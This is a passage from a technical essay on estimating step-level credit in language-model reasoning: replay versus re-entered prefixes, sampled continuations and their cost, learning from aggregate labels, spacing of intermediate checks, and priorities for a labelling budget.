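In world 1, server 1 always works and server 0 works half the time, so choosing server 1 has an average effect of $1-\tfrac12=+\tfrac12$. In world 2 the effect is $\tfrac12-1=-\tfrac12$. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no number of logs is enough to tell which server is better. One replay is enough, because with the flag restored to 1, a request to server 0 fails in world 1 and succeeds in world 2.

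Even if the logs recorded the flag, causal inference from them would still require positivity, meaning that each action sometimes occurs in each state. This agent violates positivity because it never tries server 0 when the flag is 1. Causal inference also requires conditional exchangeability, meaning that among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have worked.

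The problem disappears when the text contains the whole state. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) relies on this for teams of language-model agents. Its method reuses the recorded history up to a decision, samples alternative actions from the current policy and runs only what follows. This gives an unbiased estimate of the action's advantage if the record is the full state, which it would not be with the hidden flag.

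### Noise from re-entering the text

Even for plain text, re-entering a prefix doesn't restore a language model's state exactly. The model stores intermediate results as it writes. When it processes the same text again, it may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the consequences on grade-school mathematics problems. He chose tokens where the model's two most likely options were close in probability, then estimated each token's effect by comparing continuations from that token with continuations from the best alternative.

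In his main test, with four continuations for each option, re-entering the text changed the sign of the estimate, or moved it to or from zero, in 33.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% when he repeated the run from the stored state. Across six configurations, re-entry raised the rate by 14 to 28 percentage points over this baseline. Few changes turned a positive effect into a negative one, and the errors averaged out to about zero, but re-entry still altered which tokens looked important. Among tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the re-entry and stored-state selections had an overlap of 0.68, compared with 0.84 between two stored-state runs. All the discrepancies disappeared with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic.

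The discrepancies matter less because the estimates were already noisy. All the runs used the same random seeds, so the percentages don't include ordinary sampling error. With four continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, that error alone is about ±0.7. A developer can safely re-enter the text when averaging over many tokens, but singling out individual tokens requires exact replay and many more continuations.

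### What repeated continuations measure, and what they cost

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, sampled 50 continuations after every step of several thousand solutions to mathematics problems to measure how each step changed the chance of reaching the solution's own final answer, whether or not that answer was right. In one geometry problem, the model checked for an error twice. The first check made no difference, but the second found a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

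With 50 continuations from before a step and 50 from after it, the margin of error on the change in success rate is about ±0.2 when that rate is near 50%. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes 192 continuations at each point. Du and colleagues gained precision by assuming that the value stays constant between occasional jumps, which let them pool data from neighbouring steps.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) gives how much sampling this kind of measurement requires. Sampling $N$ continuations every $s$ tokens along a trace of $K$ tokens takes about $N(K/s+1)$ continuations, and the number of generated tokens grows as $NK^2/s$. For a 10,000-token trace with 50 continuations sampled every 100 tokens, that is 5,050 continuations. If each is as long as the remainder of the trace, they total about 25 million tokens for a single solution.

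If the value changes only once, a binary search can locate the change among 100 intervals in about seven checks. Zhang describes OmegaPRM, a labelling method that uses a similar divide-and-conquer strategy. But if a solution contains an error and then a correction, the value may be the same at both ends, and the search could miss both changes.

Continuations from one prefix also reveal little about other prefixes. Emadi shows that if the outcomes of $W$ continuations have correlation $\rho$, they are worth only

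$$W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. On grade-school problems he measured a correlation of about 0.49, so 50 continuations would count as two. This limit doesn't apply to estimating the value of one fixed prefix, because separately sampled continuations of the same text are independent. It applies to learning about a kind of step in general, where a lucky or unlucky prefix affects all its continuations. For that purpose it is better to sample a few continuations from many prefixes than many from a few.

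In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by reusing complete answers. To estimate the value of a prefix, their value model also takes as input up to 32 other answers to the same prompt, each marked right or wrong. They tested it at nine points in each of 16 solutions, using eight fresh continuations per point as the reference. The squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. The reference is noisy, with a variance of up to 0.03, so the true errors may be smaller.

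The other answers must be independent of the one being scored. When Manvi and colleagues also showed a model the scored answer and its result, the model learned to repeat that result at every token, which gave no information about steps. Their own version left out the scored answer. Used alone to reward each token, it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a competition test from 9.5% to 29.3%, compared with 11.5% for an ordinary value model. They tried only this one model, on mathematics problems scored as right or wrong.

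A high prefix value doesn't show that the prefix was worth writing. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds a control in which the model restarts from an empty prefix with the same total token budget. Only 1 of 178 experimental cells had any prefix whose value a fresh start could not reproduce. This is consistent with the jump from 52% to 94%, which is measured against the model's average next step from the same point. But a developer deciding whether to keep a partial solution or start over needs the comparison with a restart.

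### Direct step labels

If labellers judge each step directly, nobody has to divide a total among the steps. Labellers can mark each step as right or wrong, or state how much they would add or deduct for it. These amounts come closest to measuring local rewards, provided that labellers can report them accurately. A developer can check whether the summed amounts match the same labellers' preferences between whole answers. This check can expose careless labels, but it can't rule out that labellers reported advantages instead of rewards, because summed advantages would match the preferences too.

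Asking labellers how much a step mattered to the result is less realistic. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could judge this from the text. Capable models did better than a baseline based on how common important steps are, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right answers. The judges were models, but people would see the same two similar-looking checks in the geometry problem. Readers' labels are therefore better suited to measuring whether a step is correct, and continuations to measuring its effect on the outcome.

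### How the way groups form decides what totals reveal

Machine-learning researchers study a version of the ecological inference problem called learning from label proportions, in which the learner knows the features of every individual but only the total of the labels in each group. Here, an answer with a known total reward is a group, and its steps are the individuals. Makhija and Saket (2024), in *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels*, contrast learning from label proportions with multiple-instance learning, the setting of the weakest-step method.

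Even totals over groups of two steps can fail to determine the step labels. Suppose exactly one of steps x and y is good, and exactly one of y and z is good. Then either y is good and x and z are bad, or y is bad and x and z are good. Labeling any one of the three directly determines the other two, which is a reason to add a few step labels to a large set of totals.

Another obstacle, which Makhija and Saket prove, is that boosting, a method that combines weak classifiers into a strong one, can't be guaranteed to work on pairs with known totals. They construct pairs where some simple classifier matches a given share under any weighting, but no classifier of any kind matches noticeably more. No fixed labels fit all their pairs, and the same would happen with steps if a step counted as good in some answers and bad in others.

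Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Aggregated Data*, compare two ways of forming groups. Curated groups contain individuals who share a feature. Suppose a model predicts clicks on an advertisement by adding a number for a person's age group to a number for their city. To adjust the number for one age group, training needs only the sum of that group's prediction errors, which depends on its total clicks and not on who clicked. If a platform publishes total clicks by age group and by city, the model learns exactly what it would from individual labels. Chen and colleagues prove this for additive models with several common loss functions, and their experiment on advertising data agreed with the proof. A model with a separate effect for each combination of age and city would need totals for each combination.

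With random groups, the error bound grows with group size, and so did the test error in their experiment. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, calculate the loss for linear models with random features. With 100 individuals per parameter, fitting the averages of groups of ten gives an unbiased estimate, but its variance is 11 times that from individual labels. The alternative, using the group's average as every member's label, is equivalent to giving each step of an answer an equal share of the reward. It gives an estimate with a tiny variance but a squared bias of 0.81, on a scale where a model that learns nothing scores 1.

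The same writer chooses an answer's steps and determines their quality, so answers are neither curated nor random groups of steps. In the two worlds with checking steps, for example, suppose someone could shuffle the 40 steps of the four solutions into random groups of ten, with each step keeping its original reward, and learn each group's total reward. Over many shuffles, a regression would give checks an advantage of 0.6 in world 1 and 0.35 in world 2, which are the true overall gaps. A regression on the original solutions gives 0.6 in both worlds. However, raters can't score the shuffled groups, because a step's reward depends on its context.

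A developer can randomize the make-up of complete answers, for example by telling a model at random to check its work more or less often. When strong solvers both check more and write better steps, this separates the effect of checking from the effect of skill. In the variant where checks have no effect of their own, the estimate would correctly fall from 0.6 to 0. Randomizing still wouldn't distinguish world 1 from world 2, because their totals are the same.

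The choice of pairs also affects how informative each judgement is. If a check adds 0.6 to the total, a pair that differs by four checks gives about five times as much statistical information about that value as a pair that differs by one. A pair that differs by six gives only about four times as much, because raters agree so often that their choices provide less information. The best pairs contain clearly different mixes of steps but still divide raters, perhaps nine to one. The pairs should also vary in length, and some should begin differently, because pairs with shared prefixes alone leave separate branches of the tree unconnected.

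### Where to place intermediate checks

An intermediate check gives evidence about earlier steps before later ones obscure their effect further. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best in the worst case if every step weakens the evidence equally. With $m$ checks in a process of $H$ steps, the longest gap can't be shorter than $\lceil H/(m+1)\rceil$, and even spacing achieves this minimum. In his simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with placing the checks early, late or at random.

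The table applies Emadi's lower bound using the values from the critical-horizon example: 300 steps, 90% of the evidence preserved at each step, and an initial divergence of 0.1. The calculation assumes that an intermediate check requires the same resources as scoring a final outcome, and it omits a factor close to 1 for the permitted error rate.

| Checks per solution | Longest gap | Solutions needed, at least | Total cost, at least |
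|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 376,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 6 | 43 | 930 | 6,500 |
| 29 | 10 | 29 | 860 |
| 59 | 5 | 17 | 1,000 |

Checking about every ten steps is most efficient here. If some steps preserve less evidence than others, Emadi's rule is to place each check as late as the limit on evidence loss allows. A step that preserves 70% of the evidence counts as much toward that limit as 3.4 steps that preserve 90%, so checks are closer together where the evidence fades fastest.

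These checks help to judge whether a step was sound, but they don't fully identify local rewards. If raters gave an exact running total after steps 4 and 8 of a 12-step answer, the data would determine the sum for each block of four steps but not how that sum is divided among the steps.

### How to spend a limited labelling budget

For most developers, a sensible order is:

1. **Comparisons of complete answers**, with randomized and varied make-up. They are enough for training a policy on the same task, and they determine advantages without asking raters to judge anything unfinished.
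2. **Repeated continuations**, if a program can score the endings. They use computation instead of human labels. Start with evenly spaced prefixes and add more where the value jumps.
3. **Direct labels of correctness**, concentrated around those jumps and on solutions that the model never completes correctly, where continuations give no signal.
4. **Shared-prefix pairs and one-step edits**, for the few places where the developer needs to know how a particular change affects raters' preferences.
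5. **Comparisons of fragments**, only if the purpose really requires local rewards. They identify the most in theory, but they depend on raters ignoring everything outside the fragment, and the totals can't show whether they did.
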